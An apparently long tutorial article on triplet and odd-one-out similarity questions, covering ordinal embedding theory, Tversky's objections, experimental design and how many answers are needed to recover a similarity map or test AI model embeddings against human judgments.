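# Triplet comparison questions: recovering similarity structure from choices, and testing model embeddings against it

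## What a triplet question is and what its answers can show

A triplet question presents three items and asks someone to compare how alike they are. Psychologists have used such questions since the 1930s to study how people perceive things such as colours and sounds. Machine learning researchers now also use them to test whether the numbers an AI model uses to represent items group those items the way people do. The judge is whoever answers the question, which may be a lay person, an expert or a language model. Judges only make choices and never state how similar any two items are, but from many choices a researcher can work out a map on which similar items lie close together.

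### Two ways to ask

A triplet question asks about the similarity of three items, such as a cup, a mug and a teaspoon. An anchored question compares two of the items with the third, called the anchor. In "Is the cup more like the mug or the teaspoon?", the cup is the anchor. An odd-one-out question has no anchor and asks which of the three items is least like the other two.

An odd-one-out answer contains two anchored answers. Call the items i, j and k, and write d(i,j) for how dissimilar i and j are. A judge who picks k as the odd one has in effect declared i and j the most similar pair, which means

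d(i,j) < d(i,k) and d(i,j) < d(j,k).

If k is chosen as the odd one out, i and j are closer to each other than either is to k. The answer doesn't show which of d(i,k) and d(j,k) is smaller. For example, if the teaspoon is chosen from a cup, a mug and a teaspoon, the cup and mug are closer to each other than either is to the teaspoon, but the teaspoon could be closer to either of them. Only an anchored question with the teaspoon as anchor would settle that.

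Bonnardel, Beniwal and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*, treat odd-one-out answers as comparisons between similarities. They had 77 design students in India repeatedly pick the most dissimilar of three colour samples. They warn against treating the remaining pair as "similar" in any absolute sense. Two quite different colours will be left as the pair if the third is on the far side of the colour circle, and two close colours will be separated if the third is even closer to one of them.

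### Why people choose instead of rating

An alternative to triplet questions is to ask people to rate similarity, for example how similar red and purple are on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings are hard to compare across people because one person's 2 might be another person's 4, as Ellenberg and Jain (2019) point out in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*. Fenker (1972), in *Two Contemporary Problems in Multidimensional Scaling*, also doubted that people would use a numerical scale consistently over several sessions.

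Choices avoid both problems because they depend only on the order of the similarities. Suppose a judge has some inner sense of similarity s and reports the rating g(s), where g is an unknown rising function that differs from judge to judge. One judge gives red–purple an 8 and red–green a 5, while another gives them a 4 and a 3. Both will answer that red is more like purple, because a rising function preserves order. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, add that this makes it easier to combine answers from many people.

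How much better people are at choosing than at rating is an empirical question. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons*, call it widely accepted that people judge more reliably on a relative scale than on an absolute one. This is a fair report of opinion in the field, but they did not measure it themselves. Ratings are also still in use. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, observe that methods that use the numerical values directly have regained much of their popularity over the years, partly because their maps are often less cluttered and easier to interpret.

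A comparison could also involve four items (is red more like green than a cow is like a fish?). Ellenberg and Jain use only three because people find three-item questions more natural, and a shared item gives the judge something to compare against.

Each answer to a triplet question carries little information. An anchored question has two possible answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An odd-one-out answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An answer reaches these maximums only if every option was equally likely beforehand. Learning that a cup is more like a mug than like a whale provides almost no information, because the answer was predictable. A rating from 1 to 10 could in principle carry 3.3 bits, though some of that would reflect how the individual judge uses the scale. The number of possible questions also grows quickly with the number of items. A hundred items form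 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triplets, and since any of the three items can serve as anchor, 485,100 anchored questions. Researchers nearly always ask a small fraction of them. Bonnardel and colleagues used 70 of the 1,330 possible triplets of their 21 colours.

### Items as points

In 1635 the Dutch cartographer Jacob van Langren made a map of County Durham in England that came with a table of the distances between its towns. Such a table can be made by measuring the map with a ruler. Multidimensional scaling is a family of methods that do the reverse, making a map from a table of distances or similarities, and it also works on things that have no location. Groenen and Borg describe a 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code listened to pairs of signals and judged whether the two were the same. The researchers counted how often listeners confused each pair and placed the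 36 signals so that easily confused ones lay close together. The signals ran from short to long in one direction on the resulting map, and from mostly dots to mostly dashes in another.

Such a map is an embedding, which gives every item a position written as a list of numbers called coordinates. The number of coordinates is the embedding's dimension, which is 2 for a map on paper and often hundreds or thousands for an AI model. The distance between items x and y is normally the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. A similarity matrix holds the same kind of information as a table, with a row and a column for every item and a similarity value for every pair.

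A model embedding is the list of numbers that an AI model assigns to an item. A recovered embedding is a set of positions that a researcher estimates from triplet answers alone, a task called ordinal embedding. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) describes the goal as finding points in a low-dimensional space that reproduce as many of the answers as possible. Reproducing all of them may be impossible because real judges contradict themselves and one another.

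Researchers often compare model embeddings by cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows from the origin. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because it ignores the arrows' lengths, it can rank points differently than distance does. For example, (1, 0) is at distance 2 from (3, 0) and distance 1 from (1, 1), so (1, 1) is closer. But (3, 0) points in the same direction as (1, 0), so it has the higher cosine similarity. If every arrow has length 1, the two measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine).

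### Four items on a line

Put item A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7. A judge who goes by distance and never slips gives twelve anchored answers:

| Anchor | Distances to the others | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 1, C 3, D 7 | B over C, B over D, C over D |
| B | A 1, C 2, D 6 | A over C, A over D, C over D |
| C | B 2, A 3, D 4 | B over A, B over D, A over D |
| D | C 4, B 6, A 7 | C over B, C over A, B over A |

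The answers alone, without the positions, reveal the order of the items. On a line, the middle one of three items is the one outside the most distant pair. B is chosen over C when A is the anchor, and over A when C is the anchor, so A and C are the most distant pair and B lies between them. The same reasoning on the other three triplets gives the order A, B, C, D, or its mirror image.

That uses eight of the twelve answers. The remaining four concern the gaps, and two of them imply the other two. With B as anchor, A is chosen over C, so the gap AB is shorter than the gap BC. With C as anchor, A is chosen over D, so the distance from A to C is shorter than the gap CD. If A is at 0 and D is at 7, then C must lie to the left of 3.5, the midpoint between A and D, and B must lie to the left of the midpoint between A and C. The answers don't constrain the positions any further. The positions 0,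 0.1, 1 and 7 produce the same twelve answers as 0, 1, 3 and 7, and so do 0, 1, 3 and 100. The positions 0, 1, 3 and 5 do not, because C is then closer to D than to A. Of all the ways to place B and C in the right order between A and D, one eighth are consistent with the answers.

The midpoints in this example follow from a general rule. As Kleindessner and von Luxburg explain, the answer "i is closer to j than to k" means that i lies on j's side of the boundary midway between j and k. It also means that j lies inside the ball around i whose surface passes through k. Each further answer adds another constraint, and the possible positions are those that satisfy all of them.

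The odd-one-out form of the same exercise has only four questions. C is the odd one among A, B and C, and D is the odd one in each of the other three triplets. These answers imply eight of the twelve anchored answers. They don't show whether C is closer to A or to B, because all four stay the same if A and B swap positions, with B at 0 and A at 1.

### What more items settle, and what nothing settles

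Triplet comparisons cannot determine the position, orientation or scale of the arrangement, however many questions the judge answers. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement leaves every distance unchanged, and enlarging it multiplies every distance by the same factor, so no comparison changes. The axes and unit of length of a recovered embedding therefore have no meaning of their own.

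The remaining freedom, like that of B and C above, shrinks as items are added. Ellenberg and Jain prove this on a line with the same midpoint argument. Suppose many items lie between 0 and 1, with one at each end, and the judge answers every anchored question. The first item past the midpoint is closer to the right end than to the left, so any other arrangement that fits the answers must also put it past the midpoint. The same reasoning applies within each half, each quarter and so on, and repeating it from the other end bounds the error on that side. If every point between 0 and 1 lies within 0.01 of some item, two arrangements that agree on all answers can differ by no more than about 0.16 at any item, once shifted and scaled to match. If every point lies within 0.001 of an item, the limit drops to about 0.023. They also show that this guarantee is close to the best possible.

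In 2014, Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved for any number of dimensions that if the items fill a connected region ever more densely, the full set of comparisons determines their arrangement except for shift, rotation, reflection and scale. Their proof needed comparisons between any two pairs, which can involve four items. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, showed that triplets suffice. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved the counterpart for cosine similarity, with items on the surface of a sphere. There only rotation and reflection remain undetermined, since every point must stay at distance 1 from the centre. On a circle, the items must cover more than half of it, because if they cover exactly half, halving all the angles between them changes no answer.

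These theorems assume a judge who never errs, who answers every question, and whose sense of similarity behaves like distance in a space of the assumed dimension. The requirement that items fill a connected region also matters in practice. Ellenberg and Jain describe a word list that is half colours and half animals. Any judge will say that red is more like blue than like bird, but the answers cannot show whether bird is ten times or a thousand times as far from red as blue is. Moving the two clusters farther apart changes none of the answers, as with D in the four-item example. Distances within each cluster may be trustworthy even though the distance between the clusters is an artifact of the fitting procedure.

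### From colour triads to crowdsourcing

Psychologists began this work because they often did not know which qualities to measure. Torgerson (1950) pointed out in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects* that older scaling methods required the researcher to know the relevant dimensions in advance and to scale them one at a time. Davison, in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*, traces the alternative to two 1938 publications, one by Richardson, who had people judge triads, and one by Young and Householder, who supplied the mathematics for turning distances into coordinates. Torgerson developed this into a complete procedure and described its three steps in *Multidimensional Scaling*: use the judgments to place the distances between items on a common scale, estimate the constant that turns these relative distances into absolute ones,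 then find how many dimensions the distances require and where each item lies. Torgerson (1951) had already tried the procedure, in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, on colours that varied in two known ways. The two resulting dimensions agreed very well with the Munsell scales, a standard system for ordering colours.

Wide use began only after Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964 dropped the demand for exact distances. Their non-metric scaling uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities and looks for positions whose distances follow the same order. But it needs a complete ranking of all pairs, which is hard for people to provide when there are many items. From about 2007, Agarwal and colleagues, followed by other machine learning researchers, developed methods that fit positions directly to an incomplete, partly contradictory set of answers. Arias-Castro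 links the surge of interest to recommender systems and to large online studies, such as those collecting judgments on which musicians resemble each other. THINGS, a large dataset on everyday objects, is also built from crowdsourced odd-one-out answers.

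## Choosing the items, the wording and the judges

### What to put in the set

Much of the result depends on which items can appear together in a triplet. Ellenberg and Jain's word list is half colours and half animals, so about three quarters of random triplets mix the two, and the answers to those show only that judges distinguish colours from animals. The remaining quarter concern differences among colours or among animals.

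Another weakness of a list with many categories is that random triplets often give people an arbitrary or easy choice. With 20 categories of equal size, about 86% of random triplets take their items from three different categories. The choice is then often arbitrary, as with the suit, flamingo and car that Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) use to illustrate the task in *VICE*. About 14% have exactly two items from the same category and are mostly easy, and one in 400 has all three from one category. For random triplets from the 1,854 objects in THINGS, *VICE* estimates that the best possible predictor would match only 67.3% of people's odd-one-out answers (chance is 33.3%). For a set of 2,372 adjectives, the figure is 60.7%.

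A narrow set fixes this only if judges can perceive the differences within it. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, rejected random draws from large image collections because one image tended to be the outlier in every way. They also avoided near-identical images, which people cannot judge reliably. But narrow sets aren't always noisy. Muttenthaler and colleagues' method predicted 69.3% of held-out answers on a set of 36 foods, more than any predictor could reach on THINGS. The size of the differences relative to what judges can notice matters more than the number of categories in the set.

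The range of the set can also change how similar two items seem. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) had groups of 30 to 36 students rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. Some groups saw only European pairs or only American pairs, and others saw a mixture. Average similarity was higher in the mixed lists. On Tversky's account, judges ignore the fact that a country is European when every country in the list is, but take it into account when the list includes American countries. The effect was modest (p < 0.05), and a uniform rise across all pairs would not change any triplet answer, but an uneven rise would make the European part of a world map differ from a map fitted to European countries alone.

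One precaution is to deliberately choose varied items. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used 128 THINGS objects that varied in familiarity, size, and whether they were living or man-made. Comparisons between models and people gave nearly the same results with this subset as with all 1,854 objects.

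### Anchor or odd one out

An anchored question suits a study with a natural point of reference. Wang and colleagues used one to find out which outputs of image-editing programs had stayed closer to the original picture.

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue against using an anchor when the goal is a general map of similarity. A judge given an anchor may compare the other two items only on the anchor's most prominent feature. If the anchor is a fire engine, the judge may just pick the redder item. Without an anchor, the judge has to compare all three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to decide the choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues present this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

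Studdiford and colleagues call anchored and odd-one-out questions equivalent. They had 77 language models answer anchored questions and compared the resulting maps with a human map that other researchers had built from odd-one-out answers. They report that the two approaches yield comparable structures, which is a good reason to trust either one for the broad layout. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, since an odd-one-out answer settles only two of the three anchored questions about a triplet. A stricter test would have the same people answer both forms about the same triplets.

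The odd-one-out question can also be worded as "which two are most alike?" or "which one is most different?" Researchers tend to treat these as the same question. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the THINGS judges as picking the most similar pair, while Studdiford and colleagues describe them as picking the most dissimilar object. But Tversky found that judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. He asked 30 people which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another 30 which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second group, 70% chose West and East Germany as more different. If the two judgments were exact opposites, the percentages would add up to 100, but over 20 such comparisons the sum averaged 113.5. Tversky's explanation is that people attend more to shared features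 when judging similarity and more to distinguishing features when judging difference, and well-known countries have many of both.

### Similar in what respect

If judges are asked whether a red mug is more like a blue mug or a red plate, some will go by shape and others by colour. If they split evenly, a map fitted to their answers will place the blue mug and the red plate equally far from the red mug, as it would if every judge had guessed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out more generally that any two things can count as similar or dissimilar, depending on which of their properties matter.

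The remedy is to state in the question which kind of similarity to consider. Researchers can write this criterion with the people whose judgment they want to capture. IDEAlign, a method for comparing language models with experts, uses a criterion written with teachers. Wang and colleagues instead repeated the odd-one-out question about the same three images for each of many visual aspects.

For each triplet, a language model rewrote a description of a scene into three versions that differed in five to seven ways, following instructions to make the odd image depend on the aspect being compared. In one example, a golden retriever in a park, the dog lies down in one picture, the sky is overcast in another and the trees turn orange in the third. An image generator drew the pictures, and another model then removed aspects that did not visibly differ and added any that the descriptions had missed.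 Five people judged each triplet by dragging the name of each aspect onto the image that was odd in that respect, or onto "can't tell". They also chose the most different image overall. The dataset has 24,342 triplets, 257,391 combinations of triplet and aspect, and more than a million votes.

Two votes drawn at random for the same triplet and aspect agree 67.5% of the time. DreamSim, an existing measure that gives each pair of images a single score regardless of aspect, matched 65.1% of votes on the overall question but only 50.5% across all the questions. The gap of about 15 points reflects how often naming an aspect changes the answer. It probably overstates the effect for ordinary photographs, because Wang and colleagues designed the images so that different aspects would give different answers.

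Models that took the aspect into account did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored one pair of images at a time, matched 58.4% of votes. The best pairwise model that Wang and colleagues trained on their data matched 64.7%, close to the 67.5% agreement between people. A model can exceed the agreement between people by predicting the majority's choice. If four of five judges pick the same image, two random votes agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice matches 80% of votes.

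The trained measure responds to the aspect, but it doesn't separate aspects perfectly. Wang and colleagues ran it on a video of a camera circling a teacup, comparing every frame with the first. Overall similarity changed with the camera angle and the sunshine. Similarity in "number of spoons" fell when the spoon disappeared behind the cup, and similarity in "number of cups" hardly changed. But given a picture of two ducks and the aspect "number of objects", the measure scored other pictures of two ducks above pictures of two other things. The aspects also came from models, so the dataset may lack some that people notice.

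### Tversky's objection

Naming an aspect removes one source of ambiguity, but Tversky also doubted that similarity behaves like distance at all. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, yet 66 of 69 students preferred to say that North Korea is like China rather than that China is like North Korea.

He found the same asymmetry when people rated similarity or judged whether two things were the same. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "how similar is Poland to the USSR?" In another experiment, 32 people saw two letters for about a millisecond each and judged whether they were the same. One letter was a fixed standard. People mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained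 it, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard.

Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a,b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A not B) − β·f(B not A),

where f measures how much weight a set of features carries. The first term counts what the items share, the second what only a has and the third what only b has. People focus on the item they are asked about, so α is larger than β. A prominent item has many features of its own, and these cost more when it is the subject of the sentence.

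This might seem to rule out a map, but anchored questions largely avoid the problem. If the weights of separate features add up, the formula becomes

s(a,b) = (θ + α + β)·f(A and B) − α·f(A) − β·f(B).

In the question "is a more like b or more like c?", the term α·f(A) appears on both sides and cancels, so the answers are the same as those from a symmetric similarity in which both items' features have the weight β. A symmetric similarity matrix can therefore reproduce them, although a map with few dimensions may not.

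The cancellation fails if the direction of the question varies. Suppose a has 8 features, b has 12 and shares 6 of them with a, and c has 6 and shares 4 with a. If every feature weighs 1, θ = α = 1 and β = ½, then s(a,b) = 1 and s(a,c) = −1, so the answer to "is a more like b or c?" is b. The question "which is more like a, b or c?" makes b and c the subjects. Then s(b,a) = −1 and s(c,a) = 0, so the answer is c. Both wordings are common, and Studdiford and colleagues gave their models the second ("Which item is most similar to…"). A study should use the same wording for people and models throughout.

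Tversky also argued that the similarity of two items depends on which other items are shown. He showed people a neutral face and asked which of three others was most like it, with 50 people seeing each set. When the three were a frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose one particular smiling face. When he replaced the other smiling face with a second frowning one, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the same smiling face. He found a similar shift with countries. Asked which country was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary when the third option was Poland. When the third option was Norway, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Over 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

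Tversky thought a second frowning face leads people to group the frowning faces together, which makes frowning count for more. A simpler explanation is that people who think the neutral face looks like a frown now split their votes between two frowning faces. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with larger samples and then asked people to rank all the options, so that votes could not split. Tversky's effect appeared again in the choice task, averaging 4.75 points. In the rankings it was 0.41 points, which is not statistically significant, according to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

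Other items on display can still affect which one people judge most similar. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues asked 210 people which of three spirals was most like a target. Two were equally far from the target in size, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. When the third was about as good a match as its neighbour in size, people chose that neighbour less often. When the third was clearly worse, they chose the neighbour more often. Yearsley and colleagues suggest that these opposing effects explain why Tversky's result has been hard to replicate. An anchored question has only two options, so no third option can draw choices away from one of them. Neither study shows whether the third item in an odd-one-out question changes how alike the other two seem.

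### What remains of a single map

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended distance by letting context stretch the space. As Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, summarise this 1986 work, distances in a space can match human judgments very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. The squared distance between items i and j becomes

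d(i,j)² = w₁(x_i1 − x_j1)² + w₂(x_i2 − x_j2)² + …,

where x_i1 is item i's position on dimension 1 and w₁ is the weight of that dimension. Place the red mug at (0, 0), the red plate at (1, 0) and the blue mug at (0, 1), with shape as the first dimension and colour as the second. If shape has weight 0.8 and colour 0.2, the blue mug is closer to the red one. Swap the weights and the red plate is closer. The items have not moved.

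Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetry often reflects properties of individual items, which a model can add to a symmetric similarity. The cancellation in Tversky's formula fits this view because it leaves a term for each item's own features.

If similarity depended on the display in ways that no weighting could capture, a recovered map would describe only the triplets that produced it. If Nosofsky is right, the positions carry over between contexts, but a single map fitted to answers from many contexts has their average weights built in, and those may match no particular context. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the weights vary. One of their models compared images feature by feature, with weights that depended on the aspect. When they made it use the same weights for every aspect, its agreement with people fell from 63.8% to 59.8%. Born and colleagues likewise improved predictions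 of human choices by letting a context image change the weights. A researcher who wants one map should therefore fix the context as far as possible, by naming the respect and keeping the set of items constant.

### Presenting the questions

If an item always appears in the same place, a preference for that place looks like a judgment about the item. In Yearsley and colleagues' first experiment, the third spiral was always in the middle. When it was identical to one of the others, people should have chosen the two equally often, but they didn't. A second experiment used lines instead of spirals and randomised their positions, and the imbalance disappeared on trials where the third line was longer than the target. Items should also appear about equally often. In an experiment described in *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, people saw some colours ten times as often as others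 during an unrelated task, and their similarity ratings were more asymmetric afterwards.

Judges who see no difference have to guess if they can't skip the question, and their guesses enter the data as judgments. Wang and colleagues' counts imply that judges answered "can't tell" about one time in five in the training data. The researchers discarded those votes, and in the test data they dropped any aspect that three of the five judges had skipped. Discarding skipped votes removes the hardest questions, which makes the remaining judges look more reliable. It also throws away evidence, since a skipped question suggests that the options are about equally close.

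Asking judges to rate how hard each question was would separate confident choices from nearly random ones, which otherwise count the same, but it takes extra time. If several people answer each triplet, their agreement can be used instead. Wang and colleagues found that models matched people more often on questions where the judges agreed more, and that the ranking of the models stayed the same.

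Repeating triplets is also useful because a researcher with only one answer per triplet cannot tell whether a wrong prediction comes from an error in the map or from disagreement among the judges. The main THINGS data, about 1.5 million triplets, has no repeats. A separate test set has 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each, which Muttenthaler and colleagues used to estimate the 67.3% ceiling. Repeats across judges measure how much people differ, but a researcher must show the same person a triplet twice to measure that person's consistency.

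Catch trials, which have an obvious answer, identify people who click without looking. Without them, random answers shrink the apparent differences between items. If attentive judges give the most common answer 75% of the time and a tenth of all answers are random, the observed rate falls to about 71%. Wang and colleagues showed the same image twice in each catch trial, so the third was plainly the odd one out. The food study showed plus, minus and equals signs and told people to pick the plus. After this check and a limit on very fast answers, 487 of 554 participants remained.

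The THINGS researchers excluded people with suspicious response patterns. These were people who often answered too fast, and people who gave at least 200 answers and chose one screen position more than 40% of the time. The position rule works only if items are placed at random, so that an honest judge picks each position about a third of the time. Even then, an honest judge who gives only 200 answers would break the rule by chance about 6% of the time, though at 1,000 answers this almost never happens.

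### One map or several

Most studies pool the answers of many judges. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that this is justified if everyone in the population shares the same mental picture of the items. Their judges were American crowd workers, and they note that a chef might sort foods differently. Answers can also differ between cultures. In an earlier study that Evers and Lakens re-examined, 6 of 30 Chinese participants chose the frowning face from Tversky's set with two smiling faces, compared with 14 of 31 Australians. A map made from the pooled answers of such groups may not describe either group.

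Fitting each judge separately avoids this but needs far more answers from each person. The 5,301 THINGS workers who passed the checks gave about 280 answers each on average. With three objects per question, the average worker would see at most 850 objects, fewer than half of the set, and most of them only once. That is far too little data to fit a separate map for each worker.

One compromise, based on Nosofsky's weights, is to fit one set of positions for all judges and give each person or group its own weights on the dimensions. This takes far fewer answers per person, but it assumes that people differ only in what they pay attention to. A researcher who suspects larger differences, for example between experts and lay people, can fit a map to each group and test it on held-out triplets from the other. If each map predicts the other group's answers as well as its own group's, pooling the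 groups loses little.

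## How many questions to ask, and which ones

The number of possible questions grows roughly with the cube of the number of items. Any of n items can be the anchor, and the judge then compares two of the other n − 1, so there are

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

anchored questions. There are a third as many odd-one-out questions, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. For 53 items, that makes 70,278 anchored questions. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS, it makes 1.06 billion odd-one-out questions, and someone who answered one every three seconds without a break would need about 100 years.

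### Why a small share is enough

The answers are highly redundant because they all depend on the same item positions. A map of n items in d dimensions has only nd coordinates, so if a two-dimensional map describes 53 items well, all 70,278 answers follow from 106 numbers.

Suppose ten items already have positions on a line, and a judge places an eleventh by answering questions about which of two items it is closer to. Ten items can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, but only 46 of those can be their order of closeness to the new item. The order depends only on which side of each pair's midpoint the new item is on, and the 45 midpoints cut the line into 46 intervals. On a flat map the boundaries are lines instead of points, and they create at most 916 regions. Each answer carries at most one bit, so it takes at least six answers to identify one of 46 intervals and at least ten to identify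 one of 916 regions.

For k items in d dimensions, there are about k^(2d)/(2^d d!) possible orders, so placing the next item takes roughly 2d log₂ k answers. Over all n items, the total is of order d n log n. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, used this argument to prove that any method needs at least a constant times d n log n answers to guarantee a map that agrees with every comparison. For 53 items on a flat map, the exact counts of orders give a total of about 740 answers, or 1% of the possible questions.

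The proof assumes that the judge never errs and that the researcher can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also assumes that the researcher learns each item's exact position once the judge has placed it. These assumptions make the task easier, so the true requirement could be higher. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that some multiple of d n log n answers is also enough, and their simulations support this.

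Even more answers are needed when judges disagree. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked online workers anchored questions about images. On random triplets, two people agreed 68% of the time for neckties and related items from an online store, 65% for floor tiles, and 58% for letters of the alphabet. If all triplets were equally hard, 58% agreement would mean that each person gives the more common answer 70% of the time. Such an answer carries at most 0.12 bits instead of 1, so the minimum for 53 items rises from 740 answers to about 6,200. At 68% agreement, it rises to about 2,700.

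### What random questions can recover

In the example of ten items on a line, a researcher can place the new item with six questions by choosing each one to halve the remaining possibilities. Random questions are much less efficient. The new item usually lies between two neighbouring midpoints, and only the two questions with those midpoints determine the ends of its interval. A researcher choosing at random would have to ask 32 of the 45 questions to have an even chance of including both.

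Jamieson and Nowak prove more generally that a researcher who picks questions at random has to ask almost all of them to be sure the result agrees with every comparison. Their earlier paper, *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), reports a similar gap for the simpler task of ranking items by distance from one reference point. Slightly more than d log n well-chosen comparisons are enough on average, but if they are chosen at random, nearly all of them are again needed.

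Few studies need to get every comparison right. The comparisons that a random sample of questions doesn't settle are mostly near ties, where the anchor is almost equally far from both options and real judges disagree anyway. A map can get many of these wrong and still predict most answers.

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a guarantee for this more modest aim. They compare the fitted map's average loss on new triplets, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, with that of the true map. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

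8Lγ √(18 d n log n / N) + Lγ √(288 log(2/δ) / N),

where N is the number of answers, γ is the largest squared distance of any item from the centre of the map, and L is how steeply the loss can change. The theorem assumes that the triplets are uniformly random, that errors on different answers are independent and that the items lie within a bounded region. It allows judges to err, and it holds whatever rule connects distances to the probability of an answer. Recovering the distances themselves does require knowing that rule.

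Because N is under a square root in the guarantee, halving the limit on the error takes four times as many answers. Keeping the same limit while going from 53 to 106 items, in the same number of dimensions, takes about 2.3 times as many answers. That is only a little more than double because log n grows slowly.

The bound's constants are too large for it to be useful in deciding how many questions to ask. For 53 items in two dimensions, all within distance 1 of the centre, and the logistic loss (L = 1), the first term alone is 2.6 even with 70,278 answers, as many as there are possible questions. A map that puts all the items at the same point, giving every answer a probability of one half, has a loss of only 0.69. Jain and colleagues conjecture that d n log n is the right rate, but the constant factor remains unsettled.

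Simulations are a better guide to that number. In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) used datasets with known positions to generate answers to random triplets, then tested how well various methods recovered the positions from those answers. With fewer than 0.5 × nd log n answers, no method beat a random arrangement on most of the datasets. The error dropped sharply between 0.5 × nd log n and nd log n answers, and 2 × nd log n were enough for a good reconstruction.

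This is the most practical rule, but it was tested on answers without errors. When Vankadara and colleagues added errors and kept the number of answers at 2 × nd log n, every method got worse, so a study with human judges should treat the multiplier of 2 as a minimum. Researchers also have to guess d, the number of dimensions, which they usually don't know before they have data. If they plan for two dimensions and the items need six, they will collect a third of the answers the rule calls for.

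### A guarantee for odd-one-out questions

Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a formula for odd-one-out questions that has no unknown constants. It makes the number of possible maps finite by rounding every coordinate to one of k + 1 values. With n items in d dimensions, there are then (k + 1)^(nd) possible maps. For any one map, the chance that its accuracy on N random answers differs from its true accuracy by more than ε in a given direction is at most exp(−2ε²N). Multiplying this by the number of maps limits the chance that any of them is so misleading. Setting the product to δ and solving for N gives

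N ≥ (nd ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For THINGS, n is 1,854, and an earlier method described the objects with 49 dimensions, so nd is 90,846. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no coordinate above about 2.7, so rounding to steps of 0.5 gives k = 6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the calculation is

(90,846 × 1.946 + 6.9) / 0.02 ≈ 8.8 million answers.

The choice of δ hardly matters, since it contributes only the 6.9, but lowering ε to 0.05 would raise the requirement to 35 million answers. Rounding more coarsely, with k = 4, lowers the requirement only from 8.8 million to 7.3 million. THINGS workers earned about a cent per answer, so 8.8 million answers would cost about $88,000 in pay alone.

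Studdiford and colleagues report that researchers have collected 4.7 million answers for THINGS. With that many, the formula guarantees only that a map's accuracy on new triplets is within about 14 percentage points of its accuracy on the answers used to fit it.

In practice much less data is enough. The map Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to their main dataset of about 1.5 million answers predicted 63.8% of held-out answers, not far below the ceiling of 67.3%. When fitted to only 5% of the data, around 70,000 answers, which is fewer than the number of coordinates, their method still did much better than guessing. An older method fitted to the same 5% barely beat guessing, so the amount of data a study needs also depends on the fitting method. The formula is so conservative because it has to hold for every possible map at once, including those no sensible method would choose.

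### Two published budgets

Rules of the form "order d n log n" leave out the base of the logarithm, because changing it only changes the constant. But the base matters when budgeting questions, since a base-2 logarithm is 1.44 times as large as a natural one. Two studies that used language models as judges show how easily a published number can differ from what its formula gives.

In *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026) mapped 58 medical studies in two dimensions and set their budget at λ·nd·log n triplets, with λ = 2. They report 1,160 triplets, but the formula gives 2 × 58 × 2 × 4.06 = 942 with the natural logarithm and 1,359 with base 2. The reported number requires a logarithm of 5, which is ln 58 rounded up (or log₂ 58 = 5.86 rounded down). If the natural logarithm was intended, the extra triplets do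 no harm.

They describe the formula as a known lower bound on the number of triplets needed for a stable map. But the bound shows only that a number of triplets of a smaller order of magnitude would be too few. The reason to think λ = 2 is enough comes from Vankadara and colleagues' simulations with error-free answers. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues checked the choice by repeating the analysis with other values. The studies were more scattered on the map with λ = 1 and formed more compact groups with λ = 2 and λ = 4.

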